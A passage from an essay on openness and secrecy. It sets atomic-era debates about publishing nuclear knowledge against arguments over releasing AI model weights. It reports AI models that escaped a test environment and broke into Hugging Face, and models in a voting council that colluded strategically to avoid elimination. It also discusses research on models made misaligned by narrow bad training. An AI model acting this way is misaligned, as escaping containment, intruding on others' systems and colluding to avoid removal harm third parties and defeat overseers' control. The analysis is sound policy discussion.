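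Bohr at first treated openness as part of an agreement on atomic weapons. By 1948 negotiations over that agreement were failing, so he suggested that the United States offer full mutual openness as a first step. He argued that the offer would do good whatever the response, because a government that refused would be admitting that it lacked confidence in its own cause.

The proposal's weakness is that governments may need to trust each other before they open up, whereas Bohr hoped that openness would create the trust. In *Openness and stability*, Alan Cottey (2016) proposes dividing Bohr's idea of "confidence" into trust in others and the self-confidence that openness requires. A dictatorship that depends on censorship may lack this self-confidence, even if it believes its rivals are sincere. Bohr saw that openness would require greater changes from some countries than from others, and he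 asked that those countries be given help, but he had no way to make them accept the changes. His open letter did not appear in Russian until 1985, according to Suvorov (1985) in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

### The Franck report and the claim that there was no secret

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago reached similar conclusions in June 1945. The physicist James Franck chaired a committee of seven, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck report. The committee argued against using the bomb on a city without a prior demonstration. It warned that the bomb could not remain a secret American weapon "for more than a few years", because scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts. It also doubted that the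 United States could prevent an arms race by buying up the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had some of its own. The committee saw international control as the only protection.

After Hiroshima, former Manhattan Project scientists took this argument to the public. The founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept", as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) recounts. Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature, so secrecy would slow them only slightly. The use of the bomb had also revealed that it worked, which was the most valuable fact of all. That autumn, William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and published what they found, which displeased the War Department.

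Taken literally, the slogan was too broad. The carbon measurement had been worth keeping secret, as were many details of plant and weapon design. The scientists' stronger point was that keeping such secrets could delay a rival but not stop him. An article in Physics Today (1950) complained that the public debate consisted of little more than scientists calling secrecy the root of all evil and congressmen accusing scientists of wanting to talk too much. The useful questions were how long the delay would last and what anyone would do with the time.

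### Open knowledge and controlled materials

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 was the most detailed attempt to combine open science with control of the bomb. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, chaired the government committee responsible for it. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the consultants who did most of the work. Oppenheimer was the most influential scientist among them.

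The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspection alone could not stop countries from building bombs. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If countries owned such plants and merely promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to track every kilogram of material and guess what each government intended. The report therefore proposed that an international authority should own or control the uranium mines and run all the plants that could produce material for a bomb. Countries could still do research, use radioactive isotopes in medicine and operate reactors that the report considered safe.

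This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority would do its own research, including on explosives, so that it could recognise new routes to a bomb. It would also spread its plants among different countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would see this and have time to respond before it had many weapons.

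The United States would release its knowledge in stages as the system came into operation. Most science could eventually be open because the plan's controls applied to materials. The consultants hoped that mixing in other isotopes could "denature" nuclear fuel and make it useless for weapons. This does not work reliably for plutonium, but the central idea of controlling materials did not depend on it.

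### What happened instead

The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also objected to losing its veto and to foreign inspection of its economy. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American position by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

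Bohr had warned in 1945 that a late offer might look like coercion, and this one came from the only country that had the bomb. An earlier approach might also have failed, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and distrusted inspection. International ownership remains untested.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The atomic scientists had campaigned for civilian control, and The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* (2023) counts the new civilian commission among their achievements. But the act also created "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons, producing their materials and generating nuclear power. This information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to harm the United States could face the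 death penalty. The act also cut off most cooperation with Britain, which then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Franck committee had forecast "a few years", which was much more accurate than the estimate of up to twenty years from General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. But the test is imperfect evidence about secrecy, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If they are right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the bomb until about 1951. That supports the scientists' claim that no monopoly could last, though a couple of extra years could matter a great deal to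 a government able to use them.

President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and a 1954 US law made sharing easier. At a large United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War described their reactors, but weapon designs stayed secret. In March 1955, Joliot had written to Szilard that the conference would leave out many of the problems atomic energy had created. He proposed another international meeting, at which scientists would set out the dangers of atomic and hydrogen weapons.

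This openness came without most of the control that Bohr and the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had wanted. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspected some nuclear facilities but did not own them. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Kantrowitz and the cost of secrecy

Bohr had mainly argued that secrecy makes rivals more dangerous to each other. In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College who had run a large research laboratory, argued that secrecy also weakens the side that keeps it. He took his title from Bohr's remark that openness was a democracy's best weapon. He defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps rivals, but claimed that an open society gains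 more than it gives away over a long peacetime competition.

His explanation begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. New ideas often come from outsiders, who can't contribute to a project they know nothing about. Errors are harder to remove when powerful people have reasons to protect them. A critic can attack such an error in a journal if the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight, and the person with more influence wins. Secrecy also lets officials hide waste and failure, and others learn that they can safely do the same.

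Kantrowitz thought this corruption took time to spread, so secrecy could work well for a few years. That is how he explained the success of secret research in the Second World War, when new organisations recruited people who still had the habits of open science. It was also why he thought peacetime secrecy was a mistake. He still thought submarine positions should stay secret, along with the design of decoys meant to fool a missile defence. But he wanted the basic research behind decoys to be open, so that the public could judge whether the defence was likely to work.

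Kantrowitz supported his case with an argument about codes. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had objected that a handful of academic mathematicians might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if foreign agencies could miss what these mathematicians found, the NSA could miss it too, and open research would give America early warning.

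The mechanism is plausible, but Kantrowitz offers little evidence of how large its effect is. He notes that technology advanced fastest in the most open societies, but these societies also had better markets and more capital. Private companies routinely develop successful products in secret, and some secret organisations have done good technical work for decades. The NSA, for example, apparently knew of an important code-breaking method called differential cryptanalysis years before academics published it. Secrecy may do a fairly constant amount of harm to a programme, which the benefits sometimes outweigh, in which case there is no reason to expect every secret programme to decay.

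Kantrowitz's argument is also limited because it compares rival states. If openness makes America's research improve faster than the Soviet Union's, America gains. But a terrorist group with no research programme can use what it reads without having to outpace anyone else's research. Kantrowitz expected artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and nanotechnology to have military uses comparable in impact to nuclear weapons, and concluded that the world would need much more openness to live with them. His argument supports that conclusion if the danger comes from governments that watch and compete with each other, but it is of little help against a weapon that almost anyone could make.

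### Who they thought could build a bomb

Szilard's 1939 secrecy scheme assumed that only a few laboratories could make the crucial measurements and that most of them would cooperate. Joliot thought too many other laboratories could make them. Szilard feared "certain governments", above all Germany's, and neither man was worried about private individuals. Szilard wanted to deny those governments knowledge because nobody in 1939 knew how much else a bomb would require.

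By 1944 physicists knew much more about the factories needed to make a bomb. Bohr's proposed open world needed to include only countries with great industrial resources, and inspectors could hope to find their plants. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan went further and assumed that every route to a bomb required uranium mines and large facilities. If somebody had found a way to make one from common materials in a shed, international ownership of the mines would have been useless, however honestly governments cooperated.

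According to CERN Courier, some of the Chicago scientists tried to tell policymakers that many nations and "non-governmental entities" could make atomic bombs if fissionable material were available. They could favour both open science and strict control because they thought a group with the knowledge but no material was harmless.

In 1950 Bohr wrote that medical science, like physics, had created means of "extinguishing life on a terrifying scale". He again proposed universal confidence and responsibility as the remedy, but he named no scarce material that an inspector could count.

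## The case for keeping AI research open

Bohr argued for openness mainly because he feared what governments would do in secret. Advocates of open AI share this fear and extend it to the companies that build the most capable systems. They argue that whoever controls advanced AI might gain power over everyone else, and that the best protection is for everyone to have it.

### OpenAI's founding argument

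OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the statement on launch day with the ending "as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. So the statement originally made safety a condition of broad distribution, though the version on OpenAI's website no longer does.

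Musk and Altman explained their reasons to the journalist Steven Levy. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group would have a superpower that others lacked. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied, in an answer reprinted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that society restrains bad people because most people are good and can act together, and that he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in much the same way. He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

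OpenAI has since become much more closed. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the rivals that have not followed Meta in opening their models. But others still make the founders' argument, which is more convincing about who should hold power than about whether AIs can restrain one another.

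### The danger of concentrated power

A ruler who wants to abuse power normally needs many people to help, and some of them will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. AI could make these people unnecessary. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) imagines a tax agency staffed by AI systems that would pursue a government's political opponents without leaking or resigning. Barak has posts at Harvard and OpenAI but speaks only for himself. He also worries that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive branch they should be checking. He therefore wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too.

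Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible they believe they are being. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money. Likewise, he argues, one business with superintelligence would outcompete all the others, but an economy in which everyone had it would be more dynamic. According to Fortune (2025), he had already argued in 2024 that open source would prevent a small number of companies from holding all the power.

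The lawyer example is persuasive because lawyers oppose each other. If both sides have equally good lawyers, neither gains an advantage, and a judge still decides the case. Many kinds of power work like this, including much of business and politics, and there equal access protects people from domination by a rival. But if two people can each make an unstoppable pathogen, neither can block the other's, so equal access doesn't protect anyone from a person who is willing to lose along with everyone else.

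Giving everyone access to AI is also different from giving everyone control of it. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* notes that Zuckerberg stops short of calling for AI to be "democratized", perhaps because that would mean letting everyone develop the technology as well as use it. On the day his essay was published, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer, and promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. But Zuckerberg commits Meta to releasing only "some" open models. If billions of people relied on agents running on Meta's servers, they would have access to AI, but Meta would have a great deal of power over them. Zuckerberg says he shouldn't be the only person who decides what Meta releases, and he is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety criteria, which limits his own power more than the company's.

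Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection while supporting openness. He told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, partly because people need shared access to it when others can use AI to hack voting systems and benefits infrastructure. But he wants as much competition as possible, and said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI it designed, even if the models were fully open.

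*AI as commons* (Kostakis and Tympas, 2025) argues that competition is not enough. It supports open models so that researchers and citizens can find problems in them, but it also calls for public funding, democratic control and community ownership. Volunteers built the free operating system GNU/Linux hoping to make competition fairer, but the largest technology companies came to run on it. The same could easily happen with AI. Anyone can download an open model, but a company with a hundred thousand processors can run far more copies of it than a school can.

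Their best example of an alternative is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in a remote town in New Zealand. It collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days and used open-source tools to train its own model of the Māori language. It also wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against the community. Te Hiku needed open tools but kept control of its data, so even advocates of shared ownership don't always want everything to be public.

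The open-source advocate Daniel Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, adds that an institution people trust now may not deserve that trust later. People retire, resign and get fired, and their successors may have different aims. This is a good reason to worry about restricting access to AI even if today's laboratories are sincere. Nobody can recall published weights, but it may also be very hard to take exclusive control of AI away from a company or government that has used it to become powerful.

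### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

Altman hoped that many AIs would stop a bad actor. Zuckerberg applies the same idea to an AI that nobody controls. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have agents that pursue their owners' different goals. He also wants there to be several leading laboratories whose models have different values. If one system tried to seize power, the others could oppose it.

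Bostrom considered this argument in 2017 and found it "quite problematic". Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will serve people. He gives the example of our own species, whose many competing members did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet with them. AIs copied from one design may also share the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely because laboratories can reuse each other's code. Many of today's open-weight models are modified versions of a few originals.

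Suppose, for illustration, that ten equally capable AI systems each have a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would make them turn on their users. If the designs are independent, the chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion, so there will almost certainly be some sound systems to restrain the others. If all ten are copies of one design, the chance that all are flawed is 10 per cent.

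But independent designs also make it more likely that at least one system is flawed. If each of ten systems has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw, that likelihood is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for ten copies of one design. Diversity therefore helps greatly if the sound systems can contain a flawed one, but is harmful if a single flawed system can do irreparable damage before the others react. With a destruction-dominant technology, attack by definition beats defence, so more AIs means more possible attackers without an effective guard.

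Bostrom also warns that AI systems might interact in unexpected ways, as simple trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. He thinks a balance between AIs might not last unless a state was strong enough to enforce the law on them. He adds that if a variety of AIs did help, a single developer could build several evenly matched ones.

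Bostrom does describe assumptions under which openness would help. Different goals might be enough to keep the AIs in check even if their designs were similar, and separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals. A single developer has less reason to do this, because an AI with other goals wouldn't be working entirely in the developer's interest. With many developers, people might live among competing AIs much as they live among competing companies. Zuckerberg imagines something similar, but Bostrom doesn't claim that it is likely.

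The idea also depends on no AI getting far ahead. In 2015, Alexander thought AI might go very quickly from below human ability to far above it. If so, a careful developer who published her methods while still testing them would be helping a careless one, who could download them and finish first. Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach would make the most sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control. Developers currently seem fairly close together, and Zuckerberg says they copy each other's innovations within months. But he also says an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. To prevent this, he wants companies to devote the great majority of computing power to people's own goals. Publishing weights would not ensure that, because it doesn't determine who owns the computers.

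### What outsiders can do with the weights

Kantrowitz thought that secrecy protects errors from criticism, and advocates of open AI say the same about closed models. A researcher who uses a company's model over the internet can usually see only its answers, and the company may change the model halfway through an experiment or forbid the experiment. A researcher who has the weights can record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. Other researchers can then repeat the experiment on the same model.

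In 2025, for example, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied how training a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as poor medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and could examine and alter its internal activity only because Alibaba had released the weights. They compared this activity during harmful and harmless answers and found a pattern that distinguished the two. When they removed the pattern from versions of the model trained on other bad advice, much of the harmful behaviour disappeared.

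This safety research may lead to ways of detecting or repairing a badly trained model. But an OpenAI team did comparable work on the company's own closed models in the same year. The research required access to a model's internals, which a company can have without publishing anything. Open weights also let people with no connection to the company do the work, choose their own questions and publish results that the company might dislike.

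Kostakis and Tympas give a less convincing example. The YouTuber PewDiePie set up a "council" of AI models that voted on the best answer to a question, and told them he would eliminate any model that consistently failed to win votes. The models began to vote for each other strategically, even for worse answers, and he fixed this by replacing them with simpler ones. Kostakis and Tympas say he could diagnose and fix the problem because he controlled the whole system. But he could have seen the same votes and swapped the models if he had paid companies to run them. His experiment shows the value of controlling how models are combined, which doesn't require access to their weights.

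The need for outside research is therefore a reason to publish the weights of many models, but not necessarily those of the most dangerous one. Researchers can learn a lot from smaller or older models, and a company could let selected outsiders study its latest one. But results from small models may not hold for larger ones, and the company may exclude its harshest critics.

### When closed development fails

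In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help with the test. According to OpenAI (2026), one of the models was an internal prototype that the company had never meant to release, but keeping it private did not protect Hugging Face.

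Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before it knew where the attack had come from. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines, to help them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company. OpenAI says its own security team had noticed the unusual activity, but the news site The Record considers it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

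Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety "will be solved in the open". The incident supports part of this view. It shows that outsiders can suffer from a closed laboratory's mistakes without having any say in its precautions, and that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else can switch off. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, so Hugging Face's staff can use OpenAI's models to improve their defences. Closed laboratories can therefore meet some of this need too, but in this case the help came after the attack.

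If OpenAI had published the models, Hugging Face could have used them for defence, but everyone else could have removed the refusals and used them for attack. The incident therefore doesn't show that OpenAI should have published them. Hugging Face itself said that its experience was no argument against safeguards on commercial models. Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face as a company that used open models to patch vulnerabilities, but the company's own account describes using them to analyse the attack. Hugging Face could also close the holes and rebuild the affected machines, so the incident is weak evidence about technologies whose damage nobody can repair.

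Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, drew the opposite lesson from this and similar incidents, including one involving a Meta model. He asked Chan and Ortutay why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development. If laboratories can't contain their own models, that is a reason not to trust them with exclusive control, but also a reason not to have such models at all.

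Closed development can also fail through theft. Jeffries argues that a company's servers won't keep a model safe forever, since criminals have stolen data from so many companies and governments. If thieves took a closed model, they would have it and most defenders wouldn't. The strength of this argument depends on how good the security is, and a model that might be stolen in two years is still better protected than one that is free to download today.

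### Concentrated power against mass access

Barak argues that AI misuse and concentrated power are both dangers, and that many measures against one make the other worse. Restricting access to advanced models or to AI research may prevent misuse, but it leaves fewer people in control. Wide distribution has the opposite effects. He is particularly worried about concentrated power, so he wants restrictions to be narrow and to address specific, measurable risks.

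He describes how a restriction might go wrong. In his scenario, a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts all new models to the laboratories and national security agencies. Rumours spread about what these models can do. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. The scenario is hypothetical, but Bohr worried about the same mechanism, in which each government fears what the other may be hiding.

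Alexander tells a story in which sharing a technology to prevent a monopoly goes wrong. In the 1920s, the intellectual and financial elites foresee the atomic bomb and realise that one country could monopolise the world's uranium. Their physicists find another kind of bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car, though the slightest mistake in building it blows up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed. Alexander thinks OpenAI's founders were similarly risking catastrophe to prevent a monopoly. He points out that governments can break up or regulate a company that becomes too powerful, and that America did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to rule the world. This is less reassuring if the government itself abuses its power.

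Some who want to limit the spread of AI think people could accept such a monopoly if the alternative was a world in which almost anyone could make an unstoppable weapon. They expect the American and Chinese governments would have to control the most dangerous uses together, but could still let everyone use AI for medicine and most other things. AI might also make goods so plentiful that a good life for everyone would cost the rulers very little. A few rulers who cared about other people would be enough to provide it, and the more ruthless ones couldn't easily remove them if each ruler had weapons that nobody could defend against.

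The part about cost is plausible, but the part about weapons is much weaker, because such weapons protect the powerful from each other and leave everyone else exposed. North Korea's nuclear weapons make other governments reluctant to attack it, but they don't protect North Koreans from their own government. People outside the ruling group would have to rely on its generosity and could do nothing if that ended. Rulers who threaten one another with unstoppable weapons might also use them, deliberately or by mistake. Even so, someone sure that open access would kill billions could reasonably prefer this arrangement, because people who suffer under a bad government may one day get a better one. AI surveillance could make that much less likely than in the past, however.

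Barak wants to keep releasing the best models to the public, with strong safeguards and monitoring. He suggests that a North Korean intelligence officer might try to misuse an American model if the only risk were a refusal, but would hesitate if he thought the company might detect his plan. This deterrent works only while the company runs the model, because the company can't monitor an officer who runs his own copy of the weights. Barak's argument therefore supports giving very many people access to advanced AI, but it doesn't support publishing the weights of every model.

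### What an advocate of openness must deny or accept

Zuckerberg expects everyone to have "invention superpowers", so he can hardly deny that AI will speed up discovery. He also cannot deny that openness gives more people these powers, because that is its purpose. An advocate of openness who accepts both points has to answer the argument for restriction without disputing either.

One answer is that no discovery will be destruction-dominant, because defenders with AI will always be able to counter new threats. Defensive acceleration, the policy of speeding up protective technologies, is based on this hope. But defenders would have to be able to counter every cheap and terrible weapon that people could discover. Good defences against cyberattacks would not be enough if there were none against biological weapons. Barak himself expects AI to favour defence in cybersecurity but is much less sure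 about biological weapons.

Another argument for openness is that knowledge alone isn't enough to make a highly destructive weapon. Zuckerberg makes this argument about biology in Meta's essay, where he expects governments to find harmful materials easier to control than information. Advocates who rely on it accept restrictions on materials and equipment, and have to show that those restrictions would stop an attacker who had excellent advice.

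Zuckerberg also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. That is some evidence that few people want to cause such harm. But some might if the work became much easier, and with millions of users, a very small proportion would be enough to cause a significant problem.

An advocate may instead argue that a particular release poses little marginal risk because it adds little to what people can already do. This argument can justify releasing a model similar to those already available, but not being the first to release one with a dangerous new ability.

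An advocate can admit that open access may lead to a catastrophe and still prefer it because they think concentrated power is more likely to end badly or would do more harm. This position is consistent but needs some estimate of both risks, and neither Musk's original argument nor Zuckerberg's essay contains one. Zuckerberg proposes to change strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. A company that runs its own models can do that, but with open weights, dangerous copies would already be in circulation. If the technology favours destruction, the first harmful example could itself be a catastrophe.

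## How far the atomic comparison carries over to AI

The atomic bomb is a very good example for advocates of open AI who argue that knowledge alone doesn't make a weapon. Competent physicists have probably been able to design one from public sources since the 1960s. Yet in 2019 Bostrom counted only nine states with nuclear weapons, and knew of no private group that had ever had one. A person who has the design still can't build a bomb because they lack fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in which the chain reaction takes place. The atomic scientists' case for openness applies to AI only to the extent that a similar obstacle would stop a person who has a powerful model.

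### What a bomb design is worth without the material

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a country with limited resources could get with public sources. The name referred to the unknown country that analysts worried might follow France, which had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified documents on the experiment, the laboratory gave the work to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

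The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their overseers only in writing, so that facial expressions wouldn't give them hints. The laboratory had planned for the project to last one year. Dobson and Selden finished their design at the end of 1966, after the team had put in about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

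Nobody built the bomb, so this was an expert's judgement, not a test. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, because these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible.

Three person-years is very little compared with the effort of producing plutonium. The report estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Skill is another barrier. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, since much of a weapon designer's understanding doesn't transfer on paper.

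In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources. The government replied that the article contained restricted data, and that facts harmless on their own could become dangerous when combined.

Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, agreed to temporarily block publication of a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that building the bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry as well as gifted scientists and technicians, and wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in its research. Only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American explosion,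 so whatever was holding the others back was worth preserving. He also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk", since a mistaken ban on the article could be corrected later and a nuclear war could not.

The injunction lasted only a few months. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an entry in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia, recounts how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory sent a senator a letter listing published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper then published a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that revealed the secret. The government dropped the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

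No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the magazine's article. This supports the magazine's view that publication would do little harm, though the reason is the one Warren had already given, that readers had no bomb factories. The case is also evidence that secrecy is hard to maintain in peacetime, since the government's attempt to suppress the article led other people to look for and publish the same information.

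The Federation of American Scientists, whose founders had insisted in 1945 that there was no secret to keep, urged the magazine to consider the damage its article could do. It also warned the court that research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish while also raising questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The Federation thought a negotiated settlement would handle these conflicts better than a trial.

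### If bombs had been easy to make

Fissile material happens to be scarce, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons hadn't required it. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Szilard realises in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way. This is impossible, but nobody could have ruled out something like it before physicists understood the atom.

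Szilard sees that he must keep the discovery secret, and that other physicists will soon make it too. If he asks them to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but explaining would spread the secret to the people best able to use it. Meanwhile, ordinary progress in physics makes the idea easier to find, until any inventive science student could think of it.

Suppose Szilard then persuades Einstein, and together they persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban in detail without revealing the secret. It closes the university physics departments, and the dismissed professors and students wonder what could be so dangerous. Some work it out. A few tell colleagues to impress them, and an opponent of the ban may publish the secret to show that the ban is useless. Spies and careless employees also pass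 it on. Even if nobody in America talks, scientists abroad can make the same discovery.

The government could try to remove the materials instead, but civilisation can't do without metal. It could ban glass production and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for years and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects that many cities would be destroyed before the controls took effect, some of them by extortionists or by people who wanted to see what would happen. Enforcement would mean paid informers, police raids on homes and execution on the spot for anyone with banned materials. He calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too poor to make any more, and the danger returns whenever people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

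Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap. The American physicists who kept quiet in 1940 did better than his imaginary ones, but there were few of them, and they only had to delay Germany for the several years until it lost the war. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, a single leak would be enough for disaster, and the secret would have to last until someone found a defence. The thought experiment isn't evidence that any such weapon exists, but it shows how much the world's safety after 1945 depended on uranium being hard to enrich, which no government had chosen.

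Because uranium is scarce, countries can control atomic weapons. In Alexander's story of the bomb made from car parts, this scarcity looks like a problem, because whoever owns the uranium might rule the world. A bomb that needs no uranium removes that monopoly, but it also removes the safeguard.

In Alexander's story, unlike Bostrom's, nobody has to want the disaster. One careless builder is enough, so screening out malicious people wouldn't help. The AI equivalent is a system that its own builder can't control. Alexander concludes that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should", based on the assumptions that AI will improve very suddenly and that it will be hard to control.

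Someone who rejects either assumption can reject the conclusion. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also inexact. An open-source atomic bomb would be a set of plans, and the Livermore physicists drew up their own without seeing an existing design. Model weights are the finished product, so publishing them gives away much more than publishing a bomb design does. However, nobody has shown that any model now in circulation could do as much damage as an atomic bomb.

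### Chips as the fissile material of AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them propose that governments control advanced computer chips much as they control fissile material. This idea suits the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, but suits the use of published weights much less well, so the table separates the two.

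| | Atomic bomb | Training a frontier model | Running published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Basic design possible from public sources, practical skill harder to acquire | Partly public, partly held by a few companies | Ordinary computing skills |
| Scarce input | Fissile material for every bomb | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | From a personal computer to a few servers |
| Cost of another copy | More fissile material | Almost nothing once training is finished | Almost nothing |
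| Visibility to inspectors | Large plants and radioactive material | Large data centres, but their use is hard to see | Very low |
| Number of actors | Nine states | A small number of companies and states | Anyone with the file and suitable hardware |
| Deterrence | Threat of retaliation between states | Threats of sabotage, penalties for companies | Weak against anonymous or suicidal users |
| Civilian value | Power and medicine, partly separable from weapons | Very wide, often from the same model | Very wide, often from the same model |

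*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that uranium enrichment and AI training both require heavy investment and produce something that people can use for good or harm. Regulators can also measure the inputs, uranium by its level of enrichment and chips by how many operations they perform per watt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same comparison and gives the example of a 960-megawatt data-centre campus that Amazon's cloud business has beside a nuclear power plant. An inspector could find the campus as easily as the plant.

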